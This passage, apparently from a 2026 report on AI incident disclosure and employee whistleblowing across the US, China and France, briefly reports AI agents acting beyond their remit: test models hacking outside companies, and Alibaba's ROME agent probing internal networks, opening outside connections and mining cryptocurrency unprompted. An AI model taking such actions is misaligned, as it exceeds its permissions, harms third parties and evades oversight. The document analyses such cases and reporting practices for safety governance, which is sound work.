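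Hutchins has a point, since the news also advertised how capable OpenAI's models were. The August account is harder to dismiss as advertising, because it revealed that staff had seen warning signs in May and that OpenAI's monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

OpenAI had reasons both to say little about the incident and to say a lot. Fortune (2026) pointed out in August that hacking a company is a felony when a person does it, but that the law is unclear when an AI agent does. Lawyers usually prefer silence in such a situation. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its handling of the incident could affect their price, since investors don't like surprises. Either pressure could outweigh whatever engineers' upbringing had taught them about admitting mistakes.

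Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to detect its incidents and had more freedom to keep quiet about them. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic published all three six days after finding the last one. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions, so the incidents might have stayed secret had Anthropic said nothing. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of willingness to report than OpenAI's, which came after the victim had reported the attack.

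The timing also favored Anthropic, because OpenAI had just admitted something worse, and the second company to admit a problem usually suffers less for it. Anthropic's post listed several ways in which its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. The order of disclosure was not ideal, however. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that one of the three victims had still not been contacted when the public found out.

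Neither company blamed an individual in its account. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with its testing partner. It cited "a blameless postmortem culture", in which reviews look for causes instead of culprits, as its reason for planning fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI listed the models' behaviour, missing safeguards and poor escalation. Neither account covers how managers treated the staff involved, so the people who made the mistakes may still have been blamed in private, as one might expect in an individualist country.

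OpenAI then changed its rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This could matter a great deal to a nervous junior engineer, who no longer has to persuade a superior that something is wrong. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious records, and promised to monitor future tests more closely. It later tested newer models in a simulation of one of the incidents and reported that they took harmful actions substantially less often, but still "at concerning rates".

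### Failures that anyone could see

When a fault is visible from outside, the company can only choose whether to explain it. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to mention an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, where it was obvious to users. Ezell and colleagues quote xAI's explanation that a change to the chatbot's standing instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised, which put the blame on an unnamed person, and then began publishing the instructions.

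xAI looked for culprits again in January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company first blamed its users and threatened them with consequences. Eleven days later it announced technical restrictions, but journalists found that the separate Grok app could still make such images. Anthropic and OpenAI are American too, yet they explained their failures very differently.

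Through an ordinary security mistake, DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. Researchers at the security firm Wiz easily found it in January 2025. DeepSeek had no published security contact, so they sent messages to many email addresses and to LinkedIn profiles they guessed belonged to employees. The database was closed within about half an hour, so somebody had evidently read one. DeepSeek did not reply to Wiz or to the magazine *Wired*.

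DeepSeek therefore handled the error quickly without disclosing it to the public. In the same month, it announced that cyberattacks were forcing it to limit new registrations. Comparing the two responses is useful because the company, country and month are the same, but only the undisclosed problem was DeepSeek's own mistake. Staying silent about the attacks would have been difficult, though, since people who couldn't register would have wanted to know why.

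Security researchers also had a good reason to inspect DeepSeek because its app had just overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store. A less popular company could have left a similar database open for months without anyone writing about it.

In another Chinese case, a state body, the National Cyber Security Information Centre, publicly named Z.ai's chatbot app for collecting more information than its users had authorised. Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Reports that companies send to Chinese regulators may stay secret, but officials evidently publicise some failures, at least those that harm consumers and do not embarrass the government.

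In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole about 450 collections of code and training data from the French company Mistral and threatened to publish them unless somebody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach and linked it to a contaminated software component, but said its core systems and users' data were unaffected. A company has little to gain from silence once criminals are advertising its stolen data, so this case provides almost no evidence about French attitudes to admitting errors.

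### Failures that only the company could see

Alibaba voluntarily disclosed a much more awkward incident in a paper about its training system at the end of 2025. During routine training, an experimental agent called ROME probed the company's internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. A firewall detected the activity, which the research team had not noticed. *Forbes* wrote about the incident in March 2026.

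This is the closest Chinese counterpart to the American incidents of July. The researchers admitted that their agent had misbehaved and that they had missed it. Telling fellow researchers in a technical paper is less humiliating than apologising publicly, and it can even earn respect, because other scientists want to know about surprising behaviour. Professional culture may therefore have mattered more here than national culture, in which concern for face should have discouraged both this admission and MiniMax's description of its M4 model's attacks.

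Anthropic's 2025 report on the use of its model for espionage also described events that outsiders could not have seen in full. The company investigated, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate and worked with the authorities. Critics said the report lacked the technical detail other security experts needed to verify it. Like other misuse reports, it was mainly about wrongdoing by people outside the company.

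### Does the source depend on the country?

| Incident | Who noticed it | Who told the public first | What the company blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face | The models, missing safeguards and poor escalation |
| Anthropic: intrusions during tests | Anthropic | Anthropic | A badly configured test environment |
| Anthropic: espionage | Anthropic | Anthropic | Hostile users |
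| xAI: Grok's instructions | Users | Users | An unauthorised change |
| DeepSeek: open database | Wiz | Wiz | It gave no explanation |
| Z.ai: excessive data collection | A state agency | A state agency | It gave no immediate response |
| Alibaba: cryptocurrency mining | Alibaba's firewall | Alibaba | The agent's unprompted behaviour |
| Mistral: stolen code | Unclear | Apparently the thieves | A contaminated component |

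The company was the first to tell the public in two of the four American cases and one of the three Chinese cases. This is not a real difference, because replacing the espionage case with the case of Grok's images would lower the American share to one in four, below the Chinese share.

Differences between companies are somewhat clearer. Both American cases in which the company spoke first were Anthropic's. DeepSeek and Alibaba are both Chinese, but DeepSeek ignored the people who found its mistake, while Alibaba published a mistake that outsiders had not found. Two or three incidents per company are far too few to establish a habit.

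Who first tells the public about an incident seems to depend most on its type. When the main evidence was in the developer's own records, the company was first in three of the four cases and a victim was first in the other. The company was not first in any of the four cases that outsiders could see.

But this pattern is partly a selection effect. If a developer hides a failure that only it can see, the failure never becomes public and can't appear in the table. If companies disclosed only 1% of the failures that only they could see, the disclosed ones would still look like examples of openness, and the other 99% would be missing.

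A few undisclosed decisions become public later, usually because something terrible happens. According to press reports cited by the Future of Life Institute, 12 OpenAI employees flagged one user's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police because it judged that the threat fell below its threshold. Eight months later, the reports say, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police. Without the shooting, the disagreement would probably have stayed private.

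Two of the four American cases also form a single chain of events, because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. If Hugging Face had not noticed the break-in, both cases might still be unknown.

Cases like these can disprove sweeping claims and show how one event led to another. Alibaba's paper disproves the claim that Chinese developers never volunteer embarrassing failures, and OpenAI's missed warnings disprove the claim that American companies always hear bad news in time. The cases can't show how often developers in either country disclose their failures, because that would require a list of failures compiled without relying on disclosure.

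### Where the incident databases get their cases

Researchers who want more than eight cases usually turn to public databases, because few governments collect incident reports systematically. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

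The AI Incident Database depends on people who submit news reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that they submit only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media, and that almost all the reports are in English. The media coverage is already selective, because journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories.

The OECD's monitor collects news reports and uses software to group and classify them. One entry, OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics*, shows how broadly the software can apply the term "incident". It covers research that found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping. The AI-written explanation for classing this as an incident is that it violates freedom of expression. Counting entries would give this one the same weight as a break-in.

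Entries in the AI Incident Database also vary enormously in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Some entries describe one person, while others summarise a problem that affects many people, and one of these draws on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A company that publishes such figures can therefore add thousands of cases to its own record.

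A third collection, AIAAIC, has similar weaknesses. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) combined all three to study 1,331 incidents involving children, and warns that the sources rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. They capture sudden and alarming events more often than slow harms such as emotional dependence. One product can also generate many entries, and the databases may record related events separately.

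This last problem can distort a country's total. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla accounted for 39 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database and Facebook for 36, about 6% each. Together, these two American companies account for roughly an eighth of the entries. A change in how journalists cover Tesla would alter the American total even if nothing else changed.

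### More articles from Nigeria than from China

News coverage shows how large the bias between countries could be. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) collected 42,853 news articles about AI, using English keywords such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". The totals for some countries were as follows.

| | Articles | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| India | 4,957 | 11.6% |
| Japan | 1,560 | 3.6% |
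| Nigeria | 936 | 2.2% |
| China | 549 | 1.3% |
| Singapore | 468 | 1.1% |

Nigeria has no frontier developer and China has several, but Nigeria supplied 70% more articles. If the same share of every country's articles described a new incident, a database built from this sample would contain about nine Indian incidents for each Chinese one. These are counts of articles, not incidents, and each database has its own sources, so they can't be used to correct a real count. But given these figures, we should expect an English-language search to produce a low Chinese total even if Chinese developers were perfectly open.

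The companies that appear most often fit this explanation. OpenAI accounted for more of the incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* examined than any company that files with the American financial regulator, except Google's parent Alphabet. The next private companies were TikTok, Anthropic and X. China's ByteDance created TikTok, but the app's users are outside mainland China and many speak English. The count may depend more on where a product's users and the journalists who write about it are than on where its developer comes from.

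Openness can also make a company look worse, because a long, clear account of an incident is easy for others to use as an example. The World Internet Conference's report cites accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic when it gives examples of models that crossed the boundaries of their test environments. It does not include Alibaba's agent, ROME, among these examples, although staff from Alibaba Cloud contributed to the report. There may be a good reason for this, since ROME was in training rather than under test.

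Changes over time are a little safer to compare than totals, because a constant bias affects every year equally. For example, a database that records 10% of a country's incidents will contain 10 from a year with 100 incidents and 20 from the next year if there are 200, which correctly shows that they doubled. The comparison fails if foreign journalists become much more interested in that country between the two years.

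Press attention to AI has changed over time. The OECD's monitor contained about 2,700 incidents and hazards for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. The World Internet Conference warns against reading this as an equal rise in actual incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases. More public interest in AI produces more reports, but journalists ignore more failures as AI becomes routine. The paper says underreporting is probably much the larger problem. The balance could also differ between countries, since a chatbot's mistake might no longer be newsworthy in San Francisco while a Chinese model's first serious failure still made headlines abroad.

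## When AI company staff object: cases from the United States, Europe and China

Employees can tell outsiders about safety problems that a company leaves out of its own announcements. Staff at the leading American developers have repeatedly objected in public since 2024, but hardly anyone at a Chinese developer or at Mistral has. The cultural theory predicts something like this, since people in individualist countries should be more willing to take a concern outside the group. But people who protest in public have usually made several earlier decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as whether to tell a manager first.

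### Agreements not to criticise

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI released most former staff from the promise. *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign post by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after public pressure over these agreements.

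Such an agreement can silence people from any culture. An engineer with $2 million in shares could lose them all by criticising the company, on top of any damage to friendships and job prospects.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar staff from criticising the company over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Employees may therefore be afraid to criticise their employer openly even in a country with low power distance.

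Meta has enforced an agreement of this kind. In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting her memoir *Careless People* because of a severance agreement she had signed in 2017. The book was mostly about executives' behaviour and Facebook's dealings with governments, so this was not an AI safety case. But an AI engineer at Meta could reasonably wonder whether the company would treat them the same way.

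### The resignations of 2026

Several researchers resigned in 2026 and publicly explained why. *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？* (Chen, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists some of them. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, warning that the world was in peril. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind between July and September and said that frontier models might do great harm.

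Another Google DeepMind researcher, Alex Turner, left in July over a Pentagon deal that he thought lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026). He had spent months urging stronger restrictions, and about 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed the deal.

Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his accusation that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

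Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but then published a plan to continue developing AI. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) concluded that Coxon and Amodei had never disagreed about the facts.

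This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates one kind of dissent, because a senior employee could endorse a harsh critic under his own name. But Coxon was criticising a strategy that everyone at the company already knew about. If an employee revealed that a colleague had switched off a monitor by mistake and two managers had covered it up, she would embarrass particular people and perhaps expose the company to a lawsuit. Anthropic's response to Coxon does not show how it would treat her.

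Sharma, Chughtai, Engels and Turner, who resigned, also objected to where AI or their employer was heading, and none became known for exposing a particular error. Their cases show how freely staff criticise plans, which may have little to do with how readily they admit or report mistakes.

Hiring may also explain why so many protests come from the same few companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have long presented their company as the more safety-minded one, so it probably attracts people who were already worried about AI. Such a company will have more resignations over safety than one in the same city that recruits people who just want to build good software.

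### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

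Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press and wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors, said he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

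OpenAI may have had a security reason that it did not want to discuss. It reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and discovered that they had set their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the nonprofit Redwood Research at the time, to delete themselves. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs, and that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. An employer in that position might well distrust staff whose messages to outsiders it could not read. But deleted messages do not prove a leak, and the researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

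Among recorded cases at AI developers, Wang's comes closest to a test of just culture. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. Later she accidentally opened a sensitive email. By her account, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. She says OpenAI cited her access to the email as its reason for dismissing her.

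If that account is complete, an employee made an honest mistake, admitted it almost immediately and lost her job over it. Other staff would learn to keep quiet about such mistakes. If OpenAI has evidence that she read the executive's messages on purpose, it was punishing a violation, which a just culture allows. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, and most of OpenAI's own employees probably can't either. That uncertainty may discourage admissions, because someone who has just made a mistake has to guess which version to believe.

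Korbak and colleagues feared that their dismissals had made the remaining staff afraid to speak, but they were no longer there to observe this and had a personal interest in the argument. Their letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier before the dismissals. If a similar petition later attracted far fewer signatures from a workforce of about the same size, that would be some evidence of a chilling effect.

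They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. This has not happened so far. In mid-November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors it would embed in the company.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also cited a *New York Times* account of an earlier warning. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that speed was necessary to keep the models' release on schedule.

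If that is right, the employees behaved as the cultural theory predicts Americans will and told their superiors about a danger. Their superiors then had to choose between acting on the warning and keeping a release date. A survey of power distance might predict whether employees speak up, but it would be much less useful for predicting how managers respond when a competitor is about to release a better model.

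### Anonymous doubts about unreleased models

In November, staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI again spoke to journalists anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

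The companies did not deny that the problem was serious. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but very few for measuring staff opinion. Some worked outside the two companies, and a journalist writing about worried staff naturally looks for people who are worried. The story does show that the October dismissals had not stopped employees from talking to the press. It also shows that people with fairly common opinions may still want anonymity, perhaps as much because of confidentiality agreements as fear of a manager.

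### London and Paris

Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company, so its staff work partly under British law and partly under rules from California. In November 2026, some of them objected to their contracts and to their employer's customers.

The Google contracts restrict criticism of the company for life. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes employees' growing frustration with these limits. According to *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026), Google says it doesn't enforce the clause against former employees and has rewritten the contracts it offers to recruits. The researchers want it to change the old contracts too. Even an unenforced clause could keep people quiet, because employees thinking of leaving can't be sure Google won't enforce it later. Google had nevertheless scored best of nine companies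 for protecting staff who go to the media as a last resort, so a good policy score may not reflect the restrictions in a company's contracts.

Other staff sought a union ballot through the state. On 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles disputes over union recognition, to trigger one at Google DeepMind. About 1,000 employees would qualify for membership, and the law would oblige the company to respect the result. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in *WIRED*, says staff object to military contracts. A union official complained that managers had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while the company said it had acted in good faith from the start.

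A union makes speaking up less risky, because a thousand people can object together without any of them standing out. British law gives employees this option. It also suits people who feel loyal to their colleagues, so collectivism need not make staff less willing to challenge their employer.

No Mistral employee is publicly known to have resigned over safety, accused the company of hiding a danger or lost a job for doing so. French staff have fairly broad legal protection and score high on individualism, so neither law nor culture easily explains this. Perhaps Mistral's staff have had less to object to, or hardly anyone has asked them.

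### The short Chinese record

DeepSeek and Z.ai have no recorded cases either. Chen writes that no whistleblowers have appeared at Chinese AI companies, and that few people there have resigned and spoken out as Coxon did.

Chinese technology workers sometimes accuse their employers in public. In August 2021 an Alibaba employee wrote on the company's internal website that her manager had sexually assaulted her on a business trip, and that she had reported it to superiors who did nothing. Her account spread across the Chinese internet. Alibaba dismissed the manager, and two executives who had mishandled her complaint resigned. But Alibaba also dismissed ten employees for leaking her account, and a few months later dismissed her, accusing her of spreading falsehoods that had damaged the company.

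The case is more than five years old and concerned workplace abuse rather than AI safety. An Alibaba engineer could still conclude from it that publicity gets results after private complaints have failed, but that the person who causes the publicity may lose her job.

In a second case, in July 2025, an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu AI models posted a long complaint online, accusing colleagues of presenting other companies' models as Huawei's own. Huawei had already denied a similar accusation from outside. Because the author stayed anonymous, the post doesn't prove that its claims are true or even that an employee wrote it. The complaint was also about honesty and credit, not safety. At most, it suggests that Chinese AI engineers will air grievances if nobody can identify them.

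### Huxiu's explanation of the quiet

Chen published the Huxiu article two weeks after Coxon resigned. In the title, Chen asks why China is so quiet when talk of AI doom has Americans arguing. Li Yong, an analyst, provides much of the answer, starting with who holds the information.

Li argues that in the United States, the people who best understand the risks work inside private companies, and the government cannot watch what happens in their laboratories. Regulators therefore need whistleblowers, journalists, outside testers, congressional inquiries and courts to fill the gaps. Public argument is useful in such a system because it exposes problems that companies would rather not reveal.

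According to Chen, China handles AI risk through administrative procedure. The state sets the overall limits, several ministries divide the risks into specific duties, and companies register their services, undergo assessments and fix whatever officials object to. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed registration. New rules in 2026 covered chatbots that imitate people, including the danger that users become emotionally dependent on them. On this view, someone worried about a risk has less need to start a public dispute, because an official may already be working on it.

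Events after the article appeared fit the American half of the argument. OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring, and a newspaper reported the warning. Twenty members of Congress then wrote to OpenAI to ask why its earlier reply to them had not mentioned it. Without the employees, Congress might never have known what to ask. But such a letter cannot force a company to answer, so this system can reveal a problem without solving it.

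The Chinese half is weaker. Through registration, officials learn what a company says about its product before launch. They would not have learned about Marlow's loosened permission setting, or about Alibaba's agent mining cryptocurrency during training. Someone inside the company still has to notice such a problem and report it, so Chinese regulators need informants as much as American regulators do. Chen concedes much of this, writing that outsiders find it hard to verify what Chinese companies do in practice.

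Li also attributes the quiet to Chinese developers being mostly followers. Their models are less capable than the best foreign ones, so extreme dangers seem further away, and companies and officials concentrate on illegal content, data security and copyright. This explanation does not assume that Chinese people are unwilling to speak.

### Six ways to explain silence

The number of people who object in public depends on more than courage:

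**public objections = staff × share with a serious concern × share of those who go public**

Suppose an American developer has 1,000 staff, 20% of them have a serious concern about safety, and 1% of those go public each year. That makes two public objections a year. Now suppose a Chinese developer of the same size has only one every five years. It could be that only 2% of its staff (20 people) are concerned, and 1% of those go public each year, as in America. Or 20% (200 people) could be concerned, as in America, but only 0.1% of those go public each year. A journalist would see no difference between these two cases.

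The number of staff also matters. At the American rate in this example, a developer with 200 staff would have an average of 0.4 public objections a year, and about a 67% chance of none in a given year. The silence of one small company, such as DeepSeek or Mistral, is therefore weak evidence of anything. But if Chinese developers employed 20,000 people between them, the same rate would produce about 40 public objections a year, and a year with none would be very hard to attribute to chance.

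| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that could separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer concerns | Few staff express concern, even in complete anonymity | Anonymous surveys; interviews with former staff who have moved abroad |
| Private channels | Staff raise many concerns with managers or officials, who act on them | Counts of internal reports and of what changed afterwards |
| Fear | Staff express concerns anonymously but not by name | The gap between anonymous and named answers |
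| Censorship | Complaints appear online and then vanish, or appear only on foreign websites | Archives of deleted posts |
| Weaker legal protection | Reports rise after a protective law, mainly to the audiences it covers | Reporting before and after the law |
| A follower's market position | Followers are quiet in every country, and dissent grows as their models catch up | Followers elsewhere; the same company over several years |

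Some evidence supports the first explanation. The magazine Asterisk cites a Stanford report in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Chinese culture tends to treat AI as part of nature rather than a destructive force. If so, culture would reduce the share of staff who are concerned, not the willingness of concerned staff to report.

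But the public's opinions may not match those of engineers. Asterisk also warns that optimism and fear can look the same to outsiders in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Some prominent people in China discuss the risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of three leading scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said AI systems able to improve themselves will require international cooperation on safety. A founder risks less than a junior engineer by saying this, so his openness reveals little about how openly junior engineers can speak.

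At least some Chinese engineers follow the American debate directly. *Topology of "China AI"* profiles one, identified only as H, who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. He reads X every morning and debates on LessWrong, an English-language forum where people have argued about AI risk for years. One engineer who studied in California can't represent an industry, but his example suggests that some staff may express their doubts where nobody connects them with an employer.

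The most charitable explanation, and the hardest to check, is that Chinese companies resolve concerns quickly in private, so their staff have less reason to go public. This is consistent with Z.ai's claim to have a round-the-clock arrangement for contacting the government, and with the 33-country silence study, in which employees in Shenzhen reported keeping quiet out of fear unusually rarely. AIWI notes that three-quarters of the people who received whistleblowing awards from the American financial regulator had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisation. A country with many public whistleblowers may therefore be one where internal channels often fail.

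Fear would produce the same public silence. The Straits Times imagines that if an AI escaped control, Beijing would shut it down, black out the internet and "haul in those responsible". An engineer who expected to be blamed would have a strong reason not to mention that her agent had briefly left its test environment. However, Alibaba's researchers described such behaviour in a published paper. They may have felt safe because their agent did little damage, or because their managers had approved the paper.

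Censorship can't be the whole explanation. The Huxiu article repeated Coxon's warning about human extinction, criticised the Chinese system for being hard to verify, and appeared on Sina, one of China's largest websites. Chinese readers can evidently discuss AI disasters in general. Censors might still remove an accusation against a particular Chinese company. Thorbecke notes that officials also publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, and this shows employees which opinions are unwelcome. But neither censorship nor such statements would directly prevent an employee from telling her manager about a fault.

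Weak legal protection could explain the Chinese case but not the others. French employees have had better protection than Americans but have spoken out less. American employees signed the 2024 letter before California's law existed, and that law still does not protect people who take their concerns directly to the public. Researchers with good job prospects and some savings can afford to resign without much help from the law. Legal protection probably matters more to employees who want to report a mistake and keep their jobs.

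The follower explanation fits the limited evidence best, because it covers Mistral as well as the Chinese companies. The public resignations over AI's dangers came mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train some of the most capable models. Chinese developers have begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model with independent evaluations, and that DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. The follower explanation would fail if Chinese models reached the frontier and their developers' staff remained silent, because those companies would no longer be followers.

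It also explains only one kind of silence. Engineers at a company with a weaker model have less reason to fear superintelligence, but they set permissions wrongly and leave databases open as often as anyone else. If nobody at such a company ever reports such mistakes publicly, the reason must be fear, a lack of protection or a reporting channel that outsiders can't see. Coxon's resignation doesn't help explain this silence, because American engineers don't usually announce their own configuration errors on X either.

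### Asking the staff

Surveys could settle some of these questions, but the existing ones cover mainly American companies. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the American government that found significant concern about safety among workers at some leading developers. One of the report's co-authors told Perrigo that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". This finding can't be compared with anything, because it includes neither a percentage nor a figure for other countries.

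AIWI has interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers. One said that even asking about the company's whistleblowing procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A law against dismissal offers little comfort to someone who fears a dull assignment or a slower promotion, since such treatment is hard to prove. These are individual remarks, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more dissatisfied than their colleagues.

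The same organisation, AIWI, has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University on what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not to those of Mistral or any Chinese developer, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The survey therefore cannot show whether staff at the excluded companies are silent because they are content or because they are afraid.

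The survey results cannot be used to rank even the six companies, or to find out whether Anthropic's staff feel safer than xAI's. Respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI has promised not to compare companies. That promise probably makes the answers more honest, because respondents do not have to worry about making their employer look bad.

In China, frightened employees may not believe a promise of anonymity. Researchers can address this with a list experiment. A random half of the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have kept quiet about a safety problem in the past year." Respondents report only how many of the statements are true, so nobody reveals an answer to the sensitive one.

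If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20% of staff have kept quiet about a problem. The researchers can also ask a separate group directly whether they agree with the sensitive statement. If only 5% say yes, many people are hiding that they kept quiet, which suggests fear or embarrassment. If both methods give about 5%, fear is a less likely explanation, and researchers would next need to find out how many staff had noticed a problem at all.

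The method requires many respondents. With 500 in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A developer with 200 employees could not produce a useful figure alone, so researchers would have to combine responses from several companies in each country. They would also need those companies' cooperation, or another way to reach staff without making them suspect that their employer was behind the questions.

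## International reporting systems and their use for AI

Airlines, nuclear operators and health ministries have exchanged safety reports across borders for decades, and some are far more candid than others. Participants in an international system for AI would differ in the same way. All three existing systems have failed badly at least once, and governments or operators then changed them, so their history gives some idea of what works.

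### Air accidents without blame

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets the rules for investigating air accidents in an annex to its founding treaty. The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation. The countries where the plane was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and flight recorder data. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. Police and courts can hold separate inquiries.

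ICAO's rules also restrict the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings, because pilots will choose their words carefully if they expect a prosecutor to read them. A second annex extends protection to reports that airline staff file voluntarily. A national authority can still release protected material if it judges that the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations.

Involving several countries in an accident investigation makes it harder for one of them to shield its own airline. After an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, Ethiopia's investigators blamed the plane's flight-control software. American and French investigators agreed about the software but thought the final report did not adequately cover the crew's performance. Ethiopia left the Americans' latest comments out of the report, so the Americans published them.

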